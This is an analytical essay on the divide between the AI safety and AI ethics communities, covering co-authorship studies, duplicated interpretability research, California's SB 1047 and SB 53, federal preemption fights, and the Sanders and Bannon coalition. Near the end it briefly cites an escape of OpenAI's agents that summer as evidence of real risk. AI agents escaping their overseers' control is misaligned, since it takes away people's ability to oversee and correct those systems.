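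Philanthropic money is becoming harder to distinguish from company money. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new donations, much of it presumably from people who hold shares in AI companies. If a government halted the most advanced AI development, as many in the long-term camp want, those shares would lose value and the camp would have less to spend.

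## What has the separation done to research?

The camps mostly have separate funders and recruit through separate networks, so it would be surprising if their researchers often wrote papers together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. How bad that is depends on how they assigned people to camps and on what percentage would be expected by chance.

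### Who writes papers with whom?

The study began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. A search for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords reduced these to 11,831. A language model then removed papers that were not mainly about either field, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller classed papers that matched only safety keywords as safety (2,874), those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics (2,959), and those that matched both as mixed (609). They labelled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. They then linked co-authors, leaving out people with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors.

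Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. If ten researchers form 20 writing partnerships and 16 of those are within a camp, homophily is 80%. If each camp has five members, 20 of the 45 possible pairs are within a camp, so random pairing would give about 44%, and these researchers clearly prefer their own side. But if nine of the ten belong to one camp, 36 of the 45 pairs are within it, so random pairing would also give 80%, and the figure would be no evidence of a preference.

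The actual camps are much closer in size. Roytburg and Miller also report homophily of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, which is consistent with the overall 83.1% if the calculation used just two groups. For every 100 links between two safety authors, there would be about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 across the camps, so 177 of 213 links, or 83.1%, would be within a camp. With groups of those sizes, random pairing would give about 50%, so 83.1% looks like a strong preference.

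However, the labels make the preference look stronger than it is, because they are based partly on the co-authored papers themselves. Suppose a fairness researcher and an interpretability researcher, each with one earlier paper, write one together about interpretability. That paper is now half of the fairness researcher's record and moves her label towards safety, so the partnership looks less like one between camps. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this does not correct the problem, because shuffling also separates the labels from the papers that produced them. The true chance level must be above 50%, though nobody has calculated by how much. A fairer test of each partnership would label both authors using only the papers they wrote without each other.

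The rule also means that a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never share a paper, because the paper's keywords would count towards both authors' labels. Every link between the camps must therefore involve at least one mixed author. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they assigned these authors to a camp.

Some of those authors may be classified as mixed only because of the keywords. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing", "validation" and "honesty", so a fairness paper that mentions the validation of its results could count as mixed. When Silva compared classifications, the ethics labels matched closely, but Roytburg and Miller's safety group was broader. It includes work on robustness and explainability, much of which has little to do with fear of advanced AI.

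Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author are two steps apart. Among pairs with one author from each camp, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the camp labels. The table shows these percentages.

| Maximum steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
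|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, ethics authors have fewer connections to one another than to safety authors, so the shortage of connections between the camps may be partly due to ethics researchers working in small, scattered groups. At seven steps, the share connected across the camps is no longer significantly below the average within them (34.8%). The camps rarely collaborate directly, but they are connected indirectly.

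A few prolific people link nearly everyone in this research, including safety authors to ethics authors. Of the shortest chains between the two groups, 58.0% pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields is extremely fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% after they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with the division between the fields. The difference of about five percentage points is unlikely to be luck, but it is small. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero in both the real and shuffled networks.

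Counting co-authors also misses people who read and use each other's work without writing together, and the two camps have plenty of opportunity to do that. In Silva's data, 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers appeared at the same general conferences on machine learning and language. Safety grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, so the growth of safety did not push it out of publication, although the share of ethics papers at the general conferences fell to 4.2%.

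### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what papers in each field say about the other. They had a language model score 3,555 papers, except 19 whose full text was unavailable, on two scales from 1 to 4. The first scale measured how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. The second measured how far it connects the two fields' concerns. Combining high and low scores on the two scales gives four modes of engagement.

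| Mode | Discusses the other field's positions | Connects the two fields' concerns | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone improving a measure of fairness, for example, has no need to mention superintelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also instructed the model not to count a shared topic alone as engagement, so a safety paper that also covers privacy gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses ethics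 as a field.

In the AI fields, only the bridging and confrontation papers, about 2.6% of the total, discuss the other camp's positions. Like homophily, this figure needs a baseline, but nobody seems to have counted how often papers in other neighbouring fields discuss each other's positions. If the usual rate is similar, the AI camps are behaving like ordinary specialists.

The scores for the rarer modes are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the result was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

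Even so, attacks are clearly rare. Fewer than 1% of the papers confront the other field, and nearly twice as many try to bridge the two. The papers probably understate the hostility between the camps, because peer reviewers discourage polemics and people who want to write them can publish on social media or in newspapers. But they are good evidence that most researchers do their daily work without fighting the other side. The counts also give every paper equal weight, although one famous attack can damage relations more than dozens of polite papers can improve them.

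Silence could still be costly if the two fields work on the same problems without learning from each other.

### Where the subjects overlap

Ethics and safety researchers share more subjects than their public arguments suggest. Both study how to explain a model's decisions. Ethics researchers tend to ask whether an explanation helps the person affected, such as a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change, while safety researchers more often examine a model's internal workings to monitor or control it. Both groups also complain about unreliable benchmarks, including tests whose answers have leaked into the training data. Both worry about weak governance, though ethics researchers emphasise liability for harm and safety researchers emphasise technical reliability.

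Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics research overlap most strikingly in methods for learning what people value. Safety researchers want a system to follow human preferences, while ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should follow and what to do when people disagree. Neither group can make much progress without addressing the other's question, because any method for learning preferences has to learn them from particular people.

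Researchers from the two fields also engage with each other most directly on values. They debate governance too, but do their engineering work separately. Between a quarter and three eighths of the bridging and confrontation papers dealt with moral reasoning, and a similar share dealt with reward modelling, in which a system learns from human judgments. Only about 10% of disengaged papers dealt with either. None of the bridging or confrontation papers dealt with defending models against adversarial attacks, compared with 20% of disengaged papers.

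Papers that engage with the other field, or combine its concerns with their own, also seem more likely to mention discrimination as a risk but less likely to offer a method for reducing it. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, some of these papers name the other field's problem without proposing a way to address it.

Titles and abstracts in AI safety and AI ethics have become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. The fields could be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

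### Training and methods

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) argues that the apparent policy disputes of 2023 came from different ideas about knowledge. In this account, safety researchers mostly treat a model as a device that turns inputs into outputs, so they can score it and compare it with others. Ethics researchers treat a model as part of a society and ask who chose the test and whose values the test contains. The two sides can read the same benchmark result and disagree about whether the benchmark measured anything.

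Johnson took part in that year's online arguments and makes a philosophical case rather than a statistical one, but Bo and colleagues provide some evidence for it. The 93 respondents to their survey were 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (who study AI in its social setting), 25 people in governance and 10 in ethical theory or philosophy. They rated four possible harms: programmers losing their skills, minority languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hiring, and human extinction.

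Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between the disciplines in how serious they considered the four risks, either combined or individually. This suggests that disagreement about what is dangerous does not explain why the fields are separate. The main difference was that governance researchers thought the harms were more likely to have begun already. But with about 30 people in each of the three main groups, the survey could have missed a moderate disagreement.

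The groups differed more clearly over methods. For serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers rated studies with people about 0.7 points more useful than other methods on a five-point scale, while technical researchers rated them about 0.4 points more useful. Technical researchers also collaborated less with other disciplines than the sociotechnical and governance groups did.

The interviews give practical reasons for this, none of which requires disliking the other camp. One interviewee knew a researcher who was running a large study of people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, which take a few months and are then finished. Another, whose adviser cared only about improving benchmark scores, planned to slip social questions into a doctorate that would still look like standard AI research. A third avoided studying people for fear that colleagues who worked on theory would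 dismiss it as "woman" research.

Bo and colleagues conclude that the barrier is access to knowledge and people, not disagreement about what matters. That may be too generous to both camps, because the sample came mainly from a bridging conference and was unlikely to include people who despise the other side. One interviewee wanted researchers to approach the differences between fields in a structured way instead of reacting with "I hate this" or "I love this", which suggests that some dislike exists. The survey's technical and sociotechnical groups also don't correspond exactly to the safety and ethics camps, since many ethics researchers write algorithms.

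For ordinary researchers, differences in training and method still explain the gap better than hostility does. They can account for both the lack of collaboration and how rarely each camp's papers mention the other, whereas hostility should have produced more attacks. Hostility may matter more among each camp's leaders, whose public feuds can discourage younger people from approaching the other side, but neither the surveys nor the network studies measure that.

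### Work done twice

The best-documented case of duplication is in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the calculations inside a model. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied the inside of language models for years with little contact. Academic language researchers had studied them since at least 2016 and had a popular workshop from 2018. Around 2021 a second community arrived from outside the field, many of its members drawn by fear of existential risk. It published mostly on forums such as LessWrong and in private chat groups, and many of the academics did not know it existed.

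The newcomers reinvented some of the older methods. In activation patching, researchers copy internal signals from one run of a model into another to see which change the answer. A popular guide for newcomers credited the technique to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

The newcomers also repeated old arguments about probes, which are small programs that researchers train to read information, such as grammar, from a model's internal signals. Language researchers had already discovered that a badly designed probe can seem to find more information in random signals than in those of a trained model, and had developed better controls in response. When the newcomers took up probes, much of their work met the same objections. In 2023 one academic complained publicly that a safety paper had ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents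 and better baselines.

Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, so they may be inclined to see repetition where the newcomers saw progress. But they acknowledge that the newcomers brought energy and money, and that some of their discoveries excited the academics. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. The two communities' methods and vocabulary now often overlap.

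Most of the academics the safety researchers overlooked studied language rather than social harm, so this isn't quite a case of duplicating AI ethics. But it shows how the long-term camp's habits can lead to wasted work, because people who learn a field from forums and introductory guides miss whatever those sources leave out. Nobody has estimated how much time the rediscoveries took, and some of them may have been useful as independent confirmation.

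Some of the separation was also deliberate. Members of the alignment community argued against publishing interpretability research because it might help companies build dangerous systems faster. If they were right, withholding the research was worth some duplicated work.

### Work that falls between the fields

A problem in both fields may get too little attention from either. Companies train chatbots to avoid toxic language, and safety researchers regard this training as part of their job. Several studies have found that such training, and the filters that detect hate speech, can harm speakers of African American English. Silva found that researchers presented these studies as ethics work, although the studies concern side effects of safety measures.

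Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's data mention race. Race is not a substantial topic in any of the 91 papers that evaluate harmful or untrustworthy outputs, where one would most expect it. This is partly because Silva's rules usually classify work on social bias in language models as ethics. But Silva also recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from the paper's category, and only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

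Labels do not show who read the studies. Some of the studies appeared at language conferences where safety researchers also publish. Silva examined titles and abstracts, not citations. A developer could also have read the findings and changed a filter without writing a paper about it. The safety literature hardly discusses this serious side effect, but safety researchers may still have known about it.

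Bo and colleagues point to an older warning from research on explainable AI. Developers assumed that people would make better decisions if a system explained itself, but when others tested this on users, explanations sometimes made people trust the system too much and decide worse. Safety researchers who measure only the model could make a similar mistake, for instance by assuming that a human supervisor will notice what a monitoring tool reports.

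### Reasons to stay apart

One benefit of specialisation is that reviewers understand the methods they are judging. A paper on preventing an AI takeover and one on a chatbot's social judgment may both use the word "alignment" but have little else in common. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) recommends that large conferences divide alignment work into separate submission tracks, each with suitable reviewers. It cites Roytburg and Miller's results in support, though it mistakenly describes their study as an analysis of citations.

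Separate fields can also check each other's assumptions. If everyone trained in the same departments and used the same tests, they could all miss the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour more work on shared problems, accept that a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of research. They add that staying out of the argument can protect a researcher's funding from political disputes. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which technical researchers add a few human participants for appearance. It would be better to leave studies of people to researchers who know how to run them than to design them badly.

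These arguments are strongest for problems that researchers can solve separately and combine later, and weaker when one solution interferes with another, as toxicity filters can interfere with equal treatment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that making a learning system both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. If an ethics team develops a method to protect users' data and a safety team develops one to defend the model against manipulation, the company could find that the two methods do not work together, even if each works well alone.

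## What has the rivalry done to laws and campaigns?

Researchers in the two camps can ignore each other for years with little harm to themselves, but campaigners have less freedom to do so because a legislature votes on one text at a time and a governor either signs it or doesn't. The fights over AI law since 2024 are therefore a better test of whether the rivalry does damage. But AI companies lobbied in nearly all of them, so a defeat may be due more to that lobbying than to quarrels among the companies' critics.

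### California's two safety bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047. It would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator.

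| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | None |
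| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Penalties | The attorney general could sue over harm the model caused | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

The long-term camp campaigned hard for SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The bill also had support from outside that camp. Another sponsor, the youth group Encode Justice, had started out by opposing biased algorithms in criminal courts. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed the bill, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

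The near-term camp's arguments came mostly from the bill's opponents. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, deepfakes and job losses. Newsom similarly objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models for their size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

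The distraction argument gave a governor under pressure from the industry a respectable reason to veto a safety bill. It probably wasn't his main reason, because he later signed SB 53, which also singles out models by size and doesn't address discrimination. By then Wiener had dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the threat of lawsuits over harm. Anthropic had endorsed the new bill, and the other large developers fought it much less fiercely.

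Newsom's other decisions that autumn fit this explanation. He vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill to limit the use of software that disciplines or dismisses workers, after business groups opposed it. The bill dealt only with near-term harms. Industry opposition predicts the fate of all three bills better than anything the two camps said about each other.

Alex Hanna, director of research at Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR, thinks SB 1047 did harm even though it failed. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast (2026), discussed the bill as an example of bad policymaking. Hanna said it had "foreclosed" other policy on discrimination, labour protections, copyright and data transparency.

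The distraction argument can be checked against California's legislative record, which is mixed. AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated decision systems, died in August 2024. But Newsom signed a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data the day before he vetoed SB 1047 in September. Earlier that month, he signed two laws protecting actors from unauthorised digital copies. SB 1047 may have used up time and goodwill that AB 2930 needed, but opposition from business groups is enough to explain AB 2930's defeat.

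### Federal preemption

The companies' next move united the camps. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's large tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. This was federal preemption, in which a federal measure overrides state laws on the same subject. The clause threatened SB 53, which was still before the California legislature, and state laws on deepfakes, biased hiring software and chatbots for children.

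Large technology companies lobbied for the clause. Near-term groups, long-term groups, unions and child-safety organisations lobbied against it. Civil rights groups and associations of technology workers were among more than 140 organisations that signed a letter opposing it, and the safety groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation also campaigned against it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected.

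On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the clause. A compromise between Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had collapsed the day before, and once the clause was certain to fail, even Cruz, its chief advocate, voted to remove it. The turning point was Blackburn's change of mind, which came from her concern for children and for Tennessee's musicians, whose voices a state law protects from imitation.

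Unity plausibly helped, since senators of either party could point to constituents who opposed the clause. The Republican governors may have mattered more, because a Republican Senate could have ignored most of the other objectors. The allies also had an easy task, because each wanted to save a different state law and defeating the clause would save them all. They didn't have to agree on what should replace it.

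The industry's allies tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from some of them. Because an executive order can't repeal a state law, the White House still needed Congress and published a framework for legislation in 2026.

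The opposition was less firm this time. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, written in spring 2026, reports that Maria Cantwell, the most senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, broke with her party by signalling that she was open to the framework. On the other side, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, argued that states must keep the power to pass AI laws. The framework was again most likely to be attached to the defence bill, due at the end of the year.

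Anthropic, a safety-minded company, produced its own preemption bill while Congress had still not settled the matter. Politico published the confidential bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's October 2026 report, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the companies that evaluate models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

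Safety advocates led the criticism and called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Their opposition counts against the view that the long-term camp works for Anthropic. But near-term advocates could fairly say that the episode confirmed their earlier warning about letting a company write the rules for its own industry.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Opponents of the AI industry find it easier to defeat a clause together than to write one. The most ambitious attempt to state what they support is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, organiser of the 2023 pause letter, released on March 4, 2026. According to the institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition drafted the declaration in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it.

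Reports differ on its length. An AFP story, TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, gives 34 principles. The declaration itself has 33, in five groups:

- seven on keeping humans in charge, including off-switches and independent oversight of systems that may be hard to control;
- six on concentrated power, including opposition to monopolies and to government bailouts of AI companies;
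- seven on "the human experience", mostly about children, addiction and machines that pose as people;
- six on agency and liberty, including rights over personal data and a refusal to treat AI systems as legal persons;
- seven on responsibility, including legal liability for developers and criminal penalties for some executives.

One principle in the first group would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. But unlike the pause letter, the declaration consists mostly of principles that would make sense to someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy.

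This helps to explain who signed. Bengio and Stuart Russell did, and so did Meredith Whittaker, who had called the fear of extinction a "ghost story" in 2023. Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network, a funder of the near-term camp, also signed. Other signatories include Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and several Christian organisations. According to the website, more than 900 individuals and 313 organisations have now signed.

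Whittaker may have signed without changing her mind about extinction. She would lose nothing from a ban on something she thinks nobody can build, and she gets demands for privacy and against monopoly in return. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has also signed, although Transformer reports that he is now focused on achieving "superintelligence". He uses the word for models that deliver value to businesses. The term is too loose for a law if a signatory can pursue something called superintelligence while supporting a ban on it.

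The declaration leaves out much of the near-term camp's agenda. None of its 33 principles mentions bias, copyright, the electricity and water that data centres use, police use of face recognition or workers' right to bargain over AI. The union federation AFL-CIO attached a supplementary statement that fills some of these gaps. In it, the federation calls for protection of workers' civil rights, stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It also rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, which the researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots" had said the pause letter assumed.

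Discrimination, the near-term camp's founding concern, appears only in a supplement by one signatory. The organisers may have left it out of the main text because Bannon and Beck would not have signed otherwise, or because the drafters cared more about other subjects. Whether the omission was worthwhile depends on whether the coalition can win any of its other demands.

The institute's polling suggests that voters support the text's principles. In a March poll of 1,004 likely voters, 80% preferred human control with strong oversight, 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. But the institute campaigns for these principles, and respondents did not have to weigh them against cheaper products or a lead over China.

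### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On September 15, 2026, the institute brought nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom for the Pro-Human Assembly. Senator Bernie Sanders spoke first, followed by Bannon. Religious leaders and actors also took part, as did parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

The timing suited the organisers because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a week earlier, and leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown in the days before the event. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes two speakers who shared a complaint but showed little sign of agreeing on what to do about it.

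| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about the industry | Leaders who pursue profit admit they may lose control, and jobs will disappear | Arrogant "oligarchs" have power without public trust |
| China | A treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI | No chips or technology for China, and Chinese nationals out of American laboratories |
| How to act | A law banning superintelligence permanently, with a pause on advanced AI | Executive action, because Congress is too slow |

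The row on China matters most because the two positions conflict. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes Bannon as wanting to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. A government that expelled Chinese researchers would find it harder to negotiate the treaty Sanders wants. Bannon also told the audience "We're not doomers", so sharing a platform with the long-term camp did not mean he had joined it.

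*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren, another prominent progressive senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. The people who could have acted were not persuaded. On the eve of the assembly, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies should police safety themselves and that a moratorium would give China the lead. On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies signed voluntary safety standards, according to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026).

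The disagreement between Sanders and Bannon probably wasn't what kept the movement from winning a law that month, because neither the president nor the Speaker wanted one. It would matter more under leaders willing to act, because they would first have to decide whether to negotiate with China or isolate it.

### Friction on the left

Sanders had been trying to combine the camps' concerns for months. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban the construction of data centres until Congress passed a law ensuring that AI was safe, that its profits were shared and that it did not raise electricity bills. In an article for *The Nation*, Sanders (2026) listed the environmental harm from data centres, the risk of war fought by robots and the loss of human control over the planet as parts of one problem.

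Transformer notes that Sanders spoke about extinction at length when he launched the bill with his co-sponsor, Ocasio-Cortez, while she used the word "existential" for immigration raids, deepfakes and electricity costs. When reporters asked in August about Sanders's idea of halting AI, her chief of staff pointed to her work on data centres and declined to comment on the rest, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Transformer calls safety advocates "a very junior partner" in this coalition, because environmental and labour groups have more members and more lobbyists.

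The two sides have also supported rival candidates. In a North Carolina Democratic primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam. A political funding committee led by Brad Carson, a prominent safety advocate, backed the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

The North Carolina race is where the rivalry is most likely to have changed a result. The margin was small, and people who wanted stricter control of AI companies were on both sides. Nobody has shown that the committee's money decided the race, and many voters probably cared about other things. But the race left lasting resentment. A reader commenting on Transformer's article predicted that well-informed progressives would distrust Anthropic "forever" for helping to defeat Allam.

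Smaller encounters have also gone badly. On February 28 PauseAI and a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug held a joint protest in Britain. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who went because he fears that AI could cause human extinction, complained that most speeches expressed generic hostility to large technology companies, and he felt that Pull the Plug was not cooperating with PauseAI. Brian Merchant, who writes about labour and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

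### The case against Sanders

On April 29, 2026, Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on the existential threat of AI. The panelists included Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese scientists, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) quotes Sanders as saying that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". The sharpest criticism came from people who had written the reply to the pause letter.

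Five days later, Emily Bender and Hanna played clips from the panel on their podcast, with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, as their guest. Hanna found it "really disappointing" to see Sanders going deeper into "the doomer space". She complained that he mentioned data centres and labour only as asides. When Sanders admitted in one clip that he was not "a big tech guy", Bender suggested he let someone else take the lead.

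Much of the episode is mockery, but it contains several arguments, the best of which is Maréchal's about responsibility. When politicians discuss nuclear weapons, everyone understands that people decide how many to build and whether to fire them. Talk of AI seizing power, she says, blames an imaginary machine and draws attention away from the people who build, sell and profit from AI. This is a fair warning about vague language, but it applies only partly to Sanders, because his image of AI as a runaway train included the people who built it. Bender also conceded that the panel's message might have appealed to Sanders through anger at technology companies.

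Bender's objection to a treaty is weaker. She said that arms treaties bind governments, whereas this one would have governments make promises about private companies. But governments regularly make such promises. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to control what their chemical firms produce, and the Montreal Protocol phased out gases that private companies were making.

Maréchal also said she often hears progressives in Washington say they want to work with people who fear extinction, because the same policies would reduce both kinds of harm. She thinks this is impossible, because she considers the risk of extinction "made up". Even if she is right about the risk, an alliance could still help, since a law requiring independent audits could protect people from discrimination, and mistaken allies' votes for it would count as much as anyone else's. Her stronger point is that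 money from effective altruists in congressional elections, fellowships and think tanks gives progressives a motive to find the alliance reasonable.

The hosts' case depends heavily on AI being much less capable than the panel said. Hanna dismissed Krueger's statement that leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code, and Bender said that superintelligence would never exist. Krueger was right, or close to it, as AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. This gives Sanders a reason to doubt critics who tell him that the experts on his panel don't understand the technology, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near.

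Gebru's criticism had been harsher and had come earlier. In March, after Sanders released a video about AI and privacy, Gebru wrote that his job "seems to be lobbying for Anthropic", although she called privacy a real problem. She posted on the subject again on May 12. Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026) paraphrases that post, without quoting it, as arguing that anyone who describes AI as a god or a devil is advertising it. In later posts Gebru linked to articles about sexual misconduct among effective altruists and wrote that "these are the people advising Bernie Sanders".

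The remark about Anthropic misdescribes Sanders's policies. He wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI and a halt to new data centres, all of which would cost Anthropic a great deal of money. Gebru's claim about advertising is more plausible, though a company is unlikely to want advertising that calls for a ban on its next product.

Sanders doesn't seem to have answered any of them directly. The fullest reply from the left is Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which the socialist magazine Jacobin published two days after the assembly. Phillips thinks the charge of "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it, looks reasonable after the disappointments of cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and after false alarms such as the millennium bug. But a real danger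 can follow false alarms, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, where the wolf comes when people have stopped listening.

The fable shows only that an alarm can be true after several false ones. Phillips bases the claim that this alarm is true on that summer's escape of OpenAI's agents and on the insiders who resigned or spoke out. Phillips wants unions and the state to confront the industry together, and asks the left not to treat whistleblowers as "tech bros" or workers who build data centres as class traitors. Phillips therefore accepts most of what Bender and Hanna want done about present harms and rejects only their view of the risk.

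The critics were not persuaded. That week Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2026), the newsletter of Bender and Hanna's podcast, recommended reading for people who wanted to "stay grounded" amid AI doomerism. In November Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that executives had been "amping up this rhetoric" to help their companies go public and win defence contracts, and were now using it as an excuse not to go public. If both going public and declining to do so count as evidence that the warnings are self-serving, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count against the theory.

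### How opponents use the split

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear, and blamed the company for a wave of state regulation. A year later Gebru used the same phrase, saying that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture" (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026).

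Sacks and Gebru meant nearly opposite things. Sacks, who was helping to write an order against state AI laws, was complaining that there were too many rules. Gebru wants more enforcement, and her complaint was that companies were lobbying to police themselves so that courts would not hold them liable under existing laws. But a legislator who hears both may remember only that a White House adviser and a leading critic of the industry agree that safety bills are a trick.

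The vocabulary overlaps in other ways. TAG24 notes that figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the Future of Life Institute's work as "AI doomerism", a term Bender and Hanna also use for it. Trump's "HOAX" is close to the British socialist Richard Seymour's verdict that AI risk is "100 percent bullshit". These similarities don't show that Trump takes his views from the near-term camp, and he would presumably have reached the same conclusion without it. Lofgren's letter is better evidence that politicians use the camp's arguments, because she cited its concerns as a reason to oppose a particular bill.

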